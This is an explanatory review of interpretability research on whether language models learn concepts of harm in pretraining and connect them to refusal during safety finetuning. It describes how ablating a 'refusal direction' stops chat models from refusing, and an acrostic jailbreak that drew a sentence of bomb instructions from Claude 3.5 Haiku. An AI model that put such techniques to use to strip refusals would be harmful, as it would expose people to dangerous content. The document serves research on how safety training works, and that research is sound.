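# Whether language models learn concepts of harm in pretraining and connect them to refusal in safety finetuning

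## How concepts are found inside a language model, and how refusal is trained

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Chat models such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models that their developers have also trained, using examples, to decline some requests. No set of examples covers every harm a person might ask about, but a chat model may still decline a harmful request unlike any of the examples. The question is what the model learned that makes it decline such a request, and when it learned it.

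A language model may learn what poisons, frauds and threats are from ordinary text during pretraining, so that safety finetuning only connects this knowledge to refusal. Anthropic researchers proposed a version of this idea, the connection hypothesis, in March 2025. Safety finetuning could also create both the concepts and their connection to refusal, or strengthen a tendency to refuse that the model already had. Because the refusals may look the same in all three cases, researchers have to look inside the model at more than one point in its training to tell the cases apart.

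### From raw text to refusal

Pretraining comes first and takes longest. The model predicts each next token in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers, to make the correct token more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. They then had 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" on text chosen to improve code, mathematics and question answering, and another 50 or 100 billion to extend the length of text they could handle. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same sort, since web pages contain both.

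Supervised finetuning trains the base model to converse. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and continue training the model to predict the next token on these pairs. *Think Before Refusal* (2025) describes a small dataset of 1,800 ordinary instructions ("Tell me the steps for making a Tiramisu") and 200 safety examples. Each safety example pairs a request such as "Tell me the steps to make a bomb" with an answer like "I can't help with making a bomb, because it could kill people." *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023), written when no open safety dataset existed, took its questions from an Anthropic collection of people's attempts to provoke bad answers, so its safety examples cover the harms those people thought to ask about. It had GPT-3.5-turbo reword the questions as instructions and mixed the result into general instruction data.

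*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's account of its chat models of that year, reports that supervised finetuning calculated the training error only on the tokens of the answer, not those of the prompt. Training of this kind only makes the words of a refusal more probable after a given request. It doesn't require the model to label the request as harmful or name the kind of harm. Whatever inside the model distinguishes a request for a bomb from a request for a dessert must either have existed already or have formed because it helped to predict the refusal.

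Preference training usually follows. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Meta collected over a million such comparisons for Llama 2 and used them to train a reward model, a copy of the language model that outputs a score instead of text. Its basic error on a pair is −log σ(s₁ − s₂), where s₁ is the score of the chosen answer, s₂ is the score of the rejected one, and σ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The error shrinks as s₁ rises relative to s₂. Meta then trained the chat model to produce answers with high scores. In only 18% of the safety comparisons did annotators prefer a safe answer to an unsafe one; both answers were safe in 47% and unsafe in 35%. A later method, direct preference optimisation, drops the reward model and, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) explains, finetunes the language model directly on the chosen and rejected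 answers.

Safety finetuning is the part of this training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and the end result is a chat model. The share of the data that concerns safety varies widely. It is a tenth of the 2,000 pairs in *Think Before Refusal*. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 procedure, with 2.1 million examples for supervised finetuning and 150,000 preference pairs. The safety set CoCoNot supplies 10,957 of those examples (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (about 1.5%).

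### Activations and directions

Inside the model each token becomes a vector, a list of numbers that commonly runs to several thousand. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each token separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that, leaving out a rescaling step,

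h(layer n) = h(layer n − 1) + attention output + MLP output.

Researchers call this running total the residual stream. In the context of refusal, an activation is the value of that total at one layer and one token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, stresses that the additive form is useful because it lets researchers split the final result into contributions from individual components.

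Single neurons, the individual numbers in an MLP's internal vector, rarely correspond to single concepts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One explanation is superposition: the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept gets its own combination of neurons and each neuron takes part in many. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and a small calculation in the paper shows that training can favour neurons that respond to several concepts even without it. Take a network with one on/off neuron and four equally likely situations A, B, C and D, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires only in A, the network predicts the right token in A and otherwise splits its probability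 evenly among three tokens, for an average error of ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If the neuron fires in both A and B, the network always splits its probability between two tokens, and the error is ln 2, about 0.7. Training lowers the error, so it favours the neuron that fires in both A and B.

There is even less reason to expect individual numbers in the residual stream to match concepts, because no operation there acts on each number separately. Researchers therefore look for directions, which are unit vectors in activation space. The dot product x · r measures how far an activation x points along a direction r, and researchers read it as the strength of the concept. Barez and colleagues define a feature more strictly than many papers do. They call a structure in activation space a feature for a concept only if its activity both predicts the concept and causally affects it. They also warn that some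 concepts do not lie along straight lines, and they treat linear directions as an approximation that holds in some settings.

### Difference in means, ablation and steering

The simplest way to find a direction needs two sets of prompts. Run the model on harmful instructions and average the activations; do the same with harmless ones; subtract the averages and scale the result to length one:

r = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless) / length of that difference.

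Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with a harmful mean of (3, 1) and a harmless mean of (0, 1). The difference is (3, 0), because the second number is the same in both means and cancels. Dividing the difference by its length, 3, gives r = (1, 0).

Ablation removes whatever an activation has along r:

x′ = x − (x · r) r.

For x = (2.5, 4), the dot product with r is 2.5, so x′ = (2.5, 4) − 2.5 × (1, 0) = (0, 4), and the second dimension is unchanged. Steering instead adds a multiple of r, so x′ = x + αr. With α = 3, the distance between the two means, steering moves the harmless average (0, 1) to the harmful average (3, 1).

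The method picks up every average difference between the two sets, wanted or not. If the harmful instructions also happened to be longer, the second axis represented length, and the means were (3, 4) and (0, 0), then r would be (0.6, 0.8), which points more towards length than towards harm. Choosing prompts carefully reduces this problem, though nobody can match two sets of instructions in every respect except harm.

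Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the method to 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Using 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, they computed a difference vector at every layer for each formatting token between the user's instruction and the model's answer. They tested these candidates on another 32 instructions of each kind and kept the one that best stopped refusals when ablated and caused them when added, while otherwise changing the model little. They then ablated the chosen direction at all layers and tokens while the models answered 100 new harmful instructions. This reduced refusals, which had been nearly universal, and the models produced unsafe text. Adding the difference vector at a single layer made the models refuse harmless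 instructions. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be dangerous.

These models are now old, but the refusal direction found in this experiment became the main tool of later work. The experiment did not establish that the direction represents refusal itself. Arditi and colleagues selected it for its effect on refusal, and they say it might stand for "harm" or "danger", or for nothing with a plain meaning. It also need not be the only route to refusal, and Barez and colleagues use this case to warn that other structures with the same influence may remain unidentified. Because the direction came from finished chat models, the result doesn't show when it arose, which only measurements on base models can settle.

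### Sparse autoencoders

Difference in means finds only what a researcher has thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder starts without labels. It is a small network that takes an activation x and tries to rebuild it as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a direction, and each f is that direction's strength on the present token. An encoder computes the strengths, most of which are zero, and a decoder adds up the directions, weighted by their strengths. The full set of directions is called the dictionary. Training penalises both the gap between x and its reconstruction and the sum of the strengths. The second penalty pushes the network to explain each activation with few directions. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), the number of directions is a chosen multiple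 of the number of values in the activation. Bricken and colleagues trained their dictionaries on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons. They closely studied one with 4,096 directions, and their largest had 131,072.

The entries have no labels at first, so researchers or another language model look at the passages on which an entry is most active and guess what those passages have in common. If the passages all concern explosives, whether in news reports or chemistry lessons, they might label the entry "explosives". The label is an interpretation, and the entry can fail to match it. Barez and colleagues describe an entry for words that start with S that stays inactive on "short", because a more specific entry for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. An "explosives" entry could miss some explosives in the same way. Two dictionaries trained on the same activations from different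 random starting points also differ, and often fewer than half of their entries match. This makes it hard to tell whether finetuning created a feature, because an entry that appears in the chat model's dictionary but not in the base model's may result from chance in the autoencoder's training rather than a change in the language model.

Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the connection hypothesis originated, used a related method, the cross-layer transcoder, described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). A cross-layer transcoder takes in the residual stream and learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs from sparsely active features. This lets researchers trace how one feature contributes to the next. An ordinary autoencoder, which is trained to copy a single activation, does not directly allow this.

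### Reading a concept, changing it, and dating it

Researchers who study refusal make three easily confused kinds of claim about a concept: that they can read it from the model's activations, that changing it changes the model's behavior, and that the model had it before finetuning.

Researchers usually look for a concept with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell from an activation whether the concept is present. A probe can be perfectly accurate on information that the model never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) shows this with a tiny network that adds three numbers. Its middle layer holds the sum of the first two inputs, the sum of all three, and the third input alone. The output copies only the second of these values. For the inputs 2, 3 and 4, the middle layer is (5, 9, 4) and the output is 9. A probe can read the sum of the first two inputs from the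 first value without error on every input, but setting that value to zero doesn't change the output.

To predict the next word, a model has to distinguish chemistry from baking, so a probe may well separate requests for bombs from requests for cake even in a model that has never refused anything. This would show that the activations differ, but not whether any refusal depends on the difference. Researchers can test that by removing the information from the activations and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces this test to amnesic probing, a technique from 2021. Experiments with it found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information.

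Ablation gives stronger evidence than steering. If ablating a direction stops a refusal, the refusal depended on that direction, at least for the prompts tested. Successful steering shows that adding the direction can produce a refusal, but a large added vector may push activations to values that no ordinary prompt would produce.

Probing or ablating a chat model cannot show when it learned a concept. To find out whether the concept was there before finetuning, researchers have to repeat the measurement on a version of the same model from before finetuning. Ettinger and colleagues made this comparison possible for Olmo 3 by releasing its intermediate checkpoints as well as the final model from each stage. Even before finetuning, however, Olmo 3's midtraining data deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for its later training as an assistant. A concept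 found in the finished base model may therefore have come from that material, and researchers can only check this by testing the earlier checkpoints.

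## The hypothesis and the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku it came from

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) proposed the connection hypothesis in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a set of case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small chat model that Anthropic released in October 2024. At the end of the case study on refusal, they suggest that pretraining teaches the model about many distinct kinds of harm, and that finetuning then connects these to general harmful-request features, which trigger a refusal. They call their findings "suggestive" of this. They made every measurement on the finished chat model, so the findings are direct evidence of how Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses but only indirect evidence of when it acquired these concepts and connections.

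### Tracing an answer back to the prompt

The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer n is therefore a sum over all active features from layer 1 to layer n:

MLP output at layer n ≈ sum of (feature's strength × feature's output vector for layer n).

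Replacing the real MLP outputs with these reconstructions gives a "replacement model" whose parts people can label. Ameisen and colleagues report that the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had about 235 active features per token and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For each prompt, the researchers add error nodes, which hold whatever the features failed to reproduce. Nobody can interpret an error node or trace what caused it. The researchers also fix the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one, at their values from the original model's run.

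With attention fixed, the input to each feature is a sum, so the researchers can calculate how much each source contributes. One feature's contribution to another is its activity multiplied by the weight between them. Suppose a feature for a chemical danger has an activity of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a harmful-request feature, so it contributes 3. If features for the chat format contribute 1 and the error nodes 0.5, the total is 4.5, and two thirds of it comes from the chemical-danger feature.

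An attribution graph is the network of all such contributions, running from the tokens of a prompt to one token of the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers delete the nodes with little influence on the answer. This typically removes nine nodes in ten and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about a fifth. They then group the remaining features by hand, so a box labelled "harmful request" in their diagrams stands for several features they judged to belong together.

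The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers test it by changing the activity of a group of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku and looking at what the model writes. They labeled and grouped the features before measuring these effects. They give most weight to changes in the model's answer, because some of the agreement between a graph and the activity of intermediate features follows automatically from how they apply the change.

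### The bleach and ammonia advertisement

The main example is the request "Write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia." Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses, although it will write an advertisement for either product alone. Mixing the two produces chloramine, a toxic gas, so the refusal depends on a fact about the combination that the prompt does not mention. Anthropic had finetuned the model to begin refusals with "I apologize", so the researchers traced the computation back from the token "I".

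*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* presents a graph in which one group of features responds to the chat format, where a human makes a request and an assistant has to answer. Other features respond to the words for cleaning, bleach and ammonia. These lead to a group for the dangers of mixing household cleaning products. The path continues through features for a harmful request from a human, then features for an assistant that should refuse, and finally features that make "I" more probable as the first word of a refusal. The researchers say the boundaries between these last groups are fuzzy.

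A side branch leads to features for an assistant warning a user. The chat-format and refusal features normally inhibit these warning features. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that finetuning pushed the model so strongly towards its standard refusal that it suppressed an otherwise appropriate warning.

They then suppressed one group at a time and had the model write its most probable answer:

- When they suppressed the features for the dangers of mixing, the refusal and warning features weakened too, and the model wrote the advertisement. It did eventually add a warning, because the researchers had not suppressed anything in the model's own answer, where the words "bleach" and "ammonia" appeared again.
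- When they suppressed the harmful-request features, the model did not refuse immediately. The features for the specific danger were still active, and the answer resembled a public safety announcement more than an advertisement.
- When they suppressed the chat-format features, the standard refusal disappeared and the model opened with a warning.

The experiment on the harmful-request features matters most for the connection hypothesis because it shows that the model represents a specific danger separately from the general classification of a request as harmful. After the researchers suppressed the general classification, the model's representation of the specific danger still affected its answer. If the same features represented both, finetuning would have had no separate concepts to connect.

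The researchers call these changes ablations, but they set the features to minus two or minus three times their normal activity, which removes a concept and also pushes the model away from it. The results show that this refusal is sensitive to the features, but they are weaker evidence that the model would have complied if the features had only been absent.

A dangerous subject alone does not always lead to refusal. When a user asks "How do I make a bomb?", features for bombs combine with features for the word "make" to activate features for making a bomb. These activate features for requests about dangerous weapons, which lead to the harmful-request and refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues compared this with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round a model's refusals. The prompt hid the word "bomb" in the initials of "Babies Outlive Mustard Block" and asked how to make one. The model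 wrote "BOMB" and a sentence of instructions before it refused. The researchers then activated a feature for making bombs at the word "BOMB", at ten times the level it reached later in the same answer, and this could make the model refuse immediately. Activating features for bombs in general raised the probability of refusal from almost zero to only 6%. In this case, refusal was linked to the concept of making a bomb. Features learned from news reports about bombs would not have been enough without some representation of what the user wanted.

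### Links that hold across prompts

An attribution graph covers one prompt. To find more general links, Lindsey and colleagues used global weights, which estimate how strongly each feature in the dictionary affects each other feature whatever the prompt. The raw weights are misleading, as Ameisen and colleagues explain. Millions of features write to the same residual stream, so nearly every pair has some connection, including pairs that are never active together. The researchers correct for this by multiplying the raw weight V by an average of the source feature's activity, in which a token counts for more when the target feature is more active there:

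global weight = V × mean(source activity × target activity) / mean(target activity).

The correction gives a feature with a raw weight of 0.8 a global weight of 0 if it is never active alongside the target, as intended. But it also gives a global weight of 1 to a feature with a raw weight of only 0.02 and an average activity of 50. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that very weak connections can rank highly this way. A strong global link between blackmail and harmful requests may therefore come more from the two features being active in the same places than from the weights between them.

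The measure also leaves out influence that passes between tokens through attention. Harmful-request features often become active on the line break after the user's message, but the word that reveals the harm comes earlier. That word can only affect those features through attention, so the global weights could miss its contribution.

The researchers followed the global weights backwards from a general harmful-request feature and found features for specific kinds of harm, including assassination, criminals and blackmail. These features were not specific to the chat format. Following the weights forwards led to refusal features in later layers. *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* reports a similar pattern from another attempt to trace refusal backwards. The most influential feature there for a prompt about hugging was for sexual content.

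As a check, Lindsey and colleagues made attribution graphs for 200 varied harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of requests that a chat model should refuse. They ranked features by their average influence on the answer, summing the effects along every path through each graph. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused, and the global weights connected these features strongly to one another. Their output vectors formed several loose groups by meaning, which suggests that refusal involves more than a single yes-or-no classification.

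Features in one of the two categories that stood out respond to a particular harmful or dangerous concept, such as backdoors in computer hacking, and are active mostly in text of the kind used for pretraining. They increase the activity of features in the other category, which respond to many kinds of harmful request, usually in a transcript of a human talking to an assistant. The researchers also found very few refusal features in dictionaries they trained only on pretraining text.

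This survey is much broader than the bleach example but less exact. Lindsey and colleagues do not report how many kinds of harm feed the general features, or how much of the features' activity comes from those kinds of harm. They also do not report ablations across the 200 prompts. Their causal tests cover a handful of prompts, and their evidence that the same structure is widespread comes from graphs and weights in the replacement model.

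### From the finished model back to its training

The inference about when these features formed rests on where they are active. The model probably learned a blackmail feature in pretraining if the feature is active mainly in ordinary text, and probably formed a harmful-request feature during finetuning if that feature is active mainly in conversations. In their discussion, Lindsey and colleagues go a little further than "suggestive" and write that the model appears to have formed "a new abstraction" through finetuning, out of concepts from pretraining.

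This is a reasonable inference, but the researchers did not compare Claude 3.5 Haiku with its base model or follow any feature through training. A feature that is now active mainly in conversations could have existed in the base model and responded to something else, such as forum posts asking for help with a crime. Finetuning would then have changed when the feature was active rather than creating it. The dictionaries trained on pretraining text do not rule this out, because a dictionary can lack an entry for something the model represents. Moreover, the shortage the researchers describe is of refusal features, and they give no corresponding figure for harmful-request features.

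Whether a feature is active "mostly" in one kind of text depends on which texts the researchers look at. Their published examples come from two general text collections and two collections of chat transcripts. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a set of informal notes from the same team, describes how these examples can mislead. One feature seemed from the examples to be about making bombs, but it responded just as strongly to a username containing "bombay" and to a bomb emoji. It was also usually more active when the text began with a human's turn in a conversation, so even a feature for a particular concept may be partly sensitive to the chat format. The team had assigned its labels using a different, internal set of examples, which outsiders cannot check.

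Another case study in the same paper comes closer to showing that finetuning attaches an existing concept to the assistant. Researchers had continued pretraining Claude 3.5 Haiku on invented documents about odd biases in reward models, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes, and then finetuned it to act on some of these biases. Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary for this model on data without any conversations. They found a feature for the biases, which in ordinary text was active almost only where the documents discussed them. The feature was active in all 100 short questions and statements they gave the model in chat format, but in only one of them without that format. They conclude that finetuning most likely linked the feature to the assistant.

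The connection hypothesis predicts this result, but the model was trained for an unusual purpose, and here too the researchers inferred the effect of finetuning without reporting the same count from before it. However, finetuning had trained the chocolate bias directly, and most of that bias's effect on the answer came through direct connections from features for things like herbs to the word "chocolate", not through the bias feature. Finetuning therefore seems able both to connect an old concept to new behaviour and to build a direct shortcut to the same behaviour. A model might do both for refusal, with shortcuts for the requests it saw most often in safety training and a more general route for others.

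The method also limits what the refusal study can establish. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose to publish examples where the method worked. They describe these examples as proof that certain mechanisms exist in particular contexts, without claiming that the mechanisms are general. The method can't handle prompts longer than about a hundred tokens or explain why attention brings one piece of information forward and not another. A model's failure to refuse is also hard to explain with this method, because the graphs leave out inactive features.

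The informal notes describe a refusal that the method could not explain. The team asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to put together the letters "B O M B" and say how to make one. The model refused, but the graph contained no features specific to making a bomb. It still refused when the team changed "make" to "detect", although it readily answers the ordinary question "How do I detect a bomb?" When the team traced the harmful-request features backwards, they reached mostly error nodes. Anthropic speculates that the spelled-out word resembles jailbreaks that the model had learned to refuse in training, but acknowledges that the graph shows no direct evidence of this. If the guess is right, finetuning taught the model to treat a suspicious spelling as a harmful request, and a concept of harm from pretraining explains only part of the refusal.

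As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the refusal study on a later Claude model or on another company's frontier model. Comparisons between base models and chat models are the most important evidence for testing the hypothesis, and they have come mainly from smaller open models.

### Four premises and two rivals

The hypothesis combines four claims, and each could be false while the others are true:

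1. The model has features for particular kinds of harm before safety finetuning.
2. It does not yet have a general feature for harmful requests.
3. Safety finetuning creates the links from the particular features to the general one.
4. Those links cause the model to refuse.

The study of Claude 3.5 Haiku supports the fourth claim most directly, through the bleach ablations. Its evidence for the first two is the kinds of text in which features are active, and its evidence for the third is only that the links exist in the finished model. Even if the second claim were false, much of the hypothesis could still be true. Pretraining might produce a general representation of harmful requests as well as the particular ones, and finetuning might then connect the general one to refusal.

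A rival hypothesis is that finetuning builds refusal from scratch, by creating new features that detect requests the model should refuse. In the strongest version, the base model has no usable concepts of harm at all. In a weaker version, the base model can distinguish poison from food, but refusal does not depend on that distinction. The new features might, for example, respond to phrases that are common in the safety data. Jain and colleagues found that safety finetuning adds a transformation specific to unsafe inputs, which Lindsey and colleagues see as agreeing with their own results. But that finding is equally consistent with the rival hypothesis, unless someone shows that the transformation relies on features from pretraining.

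The other rival is the amplification hypothesis. Pretraining text includes people declining to help with crimes and, in recent years, chat models declining harmful requests. A base model could learn from this text that refusals often follow harmful requests. Safety finetuning would then make an existing tendency to refuse stronger and more reliable, without having to create the link between harm and refusal.

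The three accounts predict different things about a base model that has had no safety finetuning:

| Measurement on the base model | Connection | Built from scratch | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features for particular harms | Present, and the chat model's refusals later depend on them | Absent, or present but not used in later refusals | Present |
| General harmful-request feature | Absent | Absent | Probably present, but weaker |
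| Refusals when given requests in chat format | Rare, and no more common for harmful requests | Rare, and no more common for harmful requests | More common for harmful requests than for harmless ones |
| Effect of ablating harm features on any refusals | Little or none | Little or none | Fewer refusals |

Finding concepts of harm in a base model would be evidence against the strongest form of the built-from-scratch account, but it would not favour connection over amplification, since both require the base model to have those concepts. To separate those two, researchers have to test whether the base model refuses harmful requests more often than harmless ones, and whether those refusals depend on its representation of harm. A base model that refused requests for bomb instructions and cake recipes equally often would only have learned that assistants sometimes decline. To separate connection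 from the weaker built-from-scratch account, researchers have to identify the base model's harm features, find the same features in the finetuned chat model, and test whether it still refuses when they are ablated.

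## Whether models represent harm before safety finetuning

The connection hypothesis can be true only if a base model already has features for particular kinds of harm. Researchers have mostly tested the broader question of whether a base model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts. The activations clearly differ, but it is much harder to say what the difference consists of, because harmful prompts also differ from harmless ones in subject, vocabulary and length.

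### Three things a model might represent

A harm-concept feature for explosives should be active wherever explosives come up. A model might also have a general feature for harmful content, which responds to explosives, fraud and threats alike, no matter who is writing or why. A harmful-request feature responds only when someone asks the assistant for something harmful. Ideal versions of these features would treat three short texts differently:

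| Text | Explosives | Harmful content in general | Harmful request |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news report of a bombing | Active | Active | Inactive |
| "How do I build a bomb?" | Active | Active | Active |
| "How do I kill a Python process?" | Inactive | Inactive | Inactive |

"Killing" a Python process means stopping a running program. A feature that responded to violent words would be active here even though nothing harmful is happening, and if it contributed to refusal, the model would refuse harmless requests. The news report contains harmful content but no harmful request, so it separates the two.

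Most experiments on base models instead compare requests like the one for a bomb with requests like one for a cake recipe. All three features could differ between these sets, so a classifier could use any of them to tell the sets apart. Which one it uses matters for the hypothesis, because an explosives feature in a base model would support the first claim, while a general harmful-request feature would contradict the second.

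### Reading harm from a base model's activations

Arditi and colleagues asked whether the refusal direction existed before finetuning. They took four chat models and the base model of each (Llama 3 8B Instruct and Llama 3 8B, for example) and ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through them. They put a line break at the end of every instruction and recorded the activation there at every layer. They then measured how closely each activation x lined up with the chat model's refusal direction r, using cosine similarity:

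cos(x, r) = (x · r) / (length of x).

The length of r does not appear because r has length 1. A value of 1 means the two point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular.

In the base models, much as in the chat models, similarity was high on harmful instructions and low on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues take this as a sign that safety finetuning reuses a representation the base model already had.

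Unlike a trained probe, this measurement could not have overfitted to the base model, because the researchers fixed the direction using the chat model and fitted nothing to the base model. But in this experiment they only read the base models' activations and did not ablate the direction, so the result doesn't show that a base model uses it for anything.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *How Alignment and Jailbreak Work*, trained classifiers to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones using the activations of base models. The models came from five families and ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The harmful prompts came from three benchmarks of malicious requests, and GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus wrote the harmless ones. At each layer, the researchers trained two classifiers on the activation at the prompt's last token, one linear and one with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons.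 They kept 30% of the prompts for testing.

Before the first layer, the classifiers did little better than chance because the last token's vector doesn't yet hold any information about the rest of the prompt. Accuracy could approach 80% after one layer, and it passed 95% after a few more. Base and chat models had about the same accuracy. Zhou and colleagues conclude that models learn ethical concepts in pretraining and not in alignment, their word for the finetuning that follows.

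### Harm, subject and wording

Both experiments compare prompts that differ in much more than harm. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful instructions from four collections of misuse requests and their harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. "Write a tutorial on how to make a bomb" and "Explain a machine learning algorithm in one sentence" differ in subject, and the people or models who wrote the harmful and harmless instructions phrased them differently. A classifier could use these differences to tell the two sets apart without using an ethical concept.

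Zhou and colleagues ran a control that shows how serious this problem is. They first randomly labelled half of the harmless prompts 0 and the other half 1, and trained the same classifiers to predict the labels. Accuracy stayed near 50% for most of the chat models they tried and averaged at most about 67% for the others, so the classifiers were not simply memorising. They then labelled the harmless prompts according to whether GPT-4 or Claude had written them. The classifiers' accuracy, averaged across layers, was about 94% to 97%.

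The two sets of harmless prompts covered very similar subjects. Claude's prompts were longer, averaging 13.9 tokens against 9.8, and Zhou and colleagues say they cannot tell whether length explains the result. Whatever explains it, the classifiers were about as accurate on a difference with no ethical content as they were on harm. This control used chat models, but nothing suggests that classifiers would detect authorship less accurately in base models. A score of 95% on prompts like these is therefore not evidence that base models represent harm, although they may.

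Vocabulary could also explain how quickly accuracy rises. After a single layer, attention has moved information from earlier words to the last token only once. That is enough to detect which words the prompt contains, but it allows little computation for inferring what someone wants to do with a chemical.

Zhou and colleagues also observed a difference between base and chat models that isn't visible in the accuracy figures. They plotted the activations with t-SNE, a method that places similar activations close together without using labels. In Llama 2 7B's chat model, harmful and harmless prompts formed clearly separate groups after eight or nine layers, but in the base model they did not separate well. A trained classifier can find a distinction that accounts for a small part of the variation between activations, whereas t-SNE mostly shows the large ones. So finetuning appears to have made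 the distinction much more prominent, even if it was already there.

The objection applies less to the refusal direction than to a trained classifier, because Arditi and colleagues chose the direction for its effect on refusal. But a direction that controls refusal in the chat model can also carry information about subject. Suppose r is 0.8 times a direction for refusal plus 0.6 times a perpendicular direction for the subject of crime. A base model that represents the subject at a strength of 5 for a harmful prompt, and doesn't represent refusal at all, would give x · r = 0.6 × 5 = 3 for that prompt and 0 for a cake recipe. So r would separate harmful prompts from harmless ones in the base model even though the chat model only learned to represent refusal in finetuning.

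*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports evidence that this worry applies in practice. It used the same contrast between prompts to compute the chat model's refusal direction and a direction in the base model of Olmo 3 7B, the latter with 400 prompts on each side. If finetuning had merely reused the base model's direction, the two should nearly coincide, but their cosine similarity was 0.155, an angle of about 81 degrees. Directions computed from separate halves of the prompts agreed almost perfectly within each model, so noise in the estimates does not explain the gap. The similarity was still higher than chance, since two random directions in a space of that size would have a similarity of about 0.012. A stricter comparison, which accounts for how the activations are spread out, gave at most 0.070 in 95% of cases.

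Both findings can be right. Suppose the averages for harmful and harmless prompts in a base model lie 20 units apart. Along a direction whose cosine similarity with that difference is 0.155, they lie 20 × 0.155 = 3.1 units apart. If single prompts vary by only about 1 unit along that direction, the two groups will hardly overlap, even though the direction captures just 2.4% (0.155 squared) of the squared distance between the averages. The chat model's direction can therefore separate prompts in a base model even if it is far from the main direction that distinguishes them there. Another possible explanation is that Olmo 3 differs from the older models that Arditi and colleagues used.

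*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) supports the view that finetuning changes the refusal direction. It computed refusal directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts in base models and in their finetuned versions. The base models' directions had only a limited effect on refusal when applied to the finetuned models. This held for models as different in size as Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B.

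Matching the prompts would address this, for example by pairing "How do I kill a Python process?" with a request that has the same wording but a human victim. None of these base-model experiments used matched prompts. Reblitz-Richardson used 42 matched pairs of requests, but to study what refusal depends on in the finished chat model. Repeating the base-model test in Appendix J of Arditi and colleagues' paper with matched pairs would take little work and would show how much of the original separation comes from subject and wording.

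### Many kinds of harm, or one difference from Alpaca

The first claim of the hypothesis is about particular harms, so a test should look for each one separately. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, including racial hate, employment scams and weapons. Each probe learned to distinguish ten prompts about its kind of harm from ten Alpaca prompts. The probes' average accuracy was 0.90 on held-out data from the same collections. The researchers then combined the probes, counting a prompt as harmful if any probe classified it as harmful, and tested them on 100 harmful prompts from another benchmark and 100 school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell to 0.65, where guessing would give 0.50.

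They also measured how much the 55 directions differed. At every layer but the second-to-last, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length. Taken at face value, this would mean that the model has one representation of harm, with little to distinguish a scam from a weapon, which would weaken the case for the connection hypothesis.

This result could simply come from the experiment's design. Every probe contrasts one kind of harm with Alpaca, so every probe can use whatever separates the harmful collection as a whole from Alpaca. If this shared difference has length 10, and each kind of harm adds its own component of length 2, perpendicular to all the others, the shared direction accounts for about 96% (100/104) of the squared length. The calculation would then give a result of one even if 55 separate representations of harm were present.

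The words that score highest on the probes suggest that the weapons probe has learned something other than weapons. Shah and colleagues listed the top ten words for several kinds of harm. The lists for weapons and data theft, taken from different layers, share nine of their ten words, including "the", "Halifax", "spokesman" and "precise". They differ only in that the weapons list includes "terrorism" and the data theft list includes "hardware".

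Comparing each kind of harm with the other 54 would have been a better test of whether the models distinguish them. The researchers used only finished chat models, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2 7B Instruct, so even a clear result would not have shown what pretraining contributed. The best evidence for separate features is still the study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was also a chat model.

### Following a representation through pretraining

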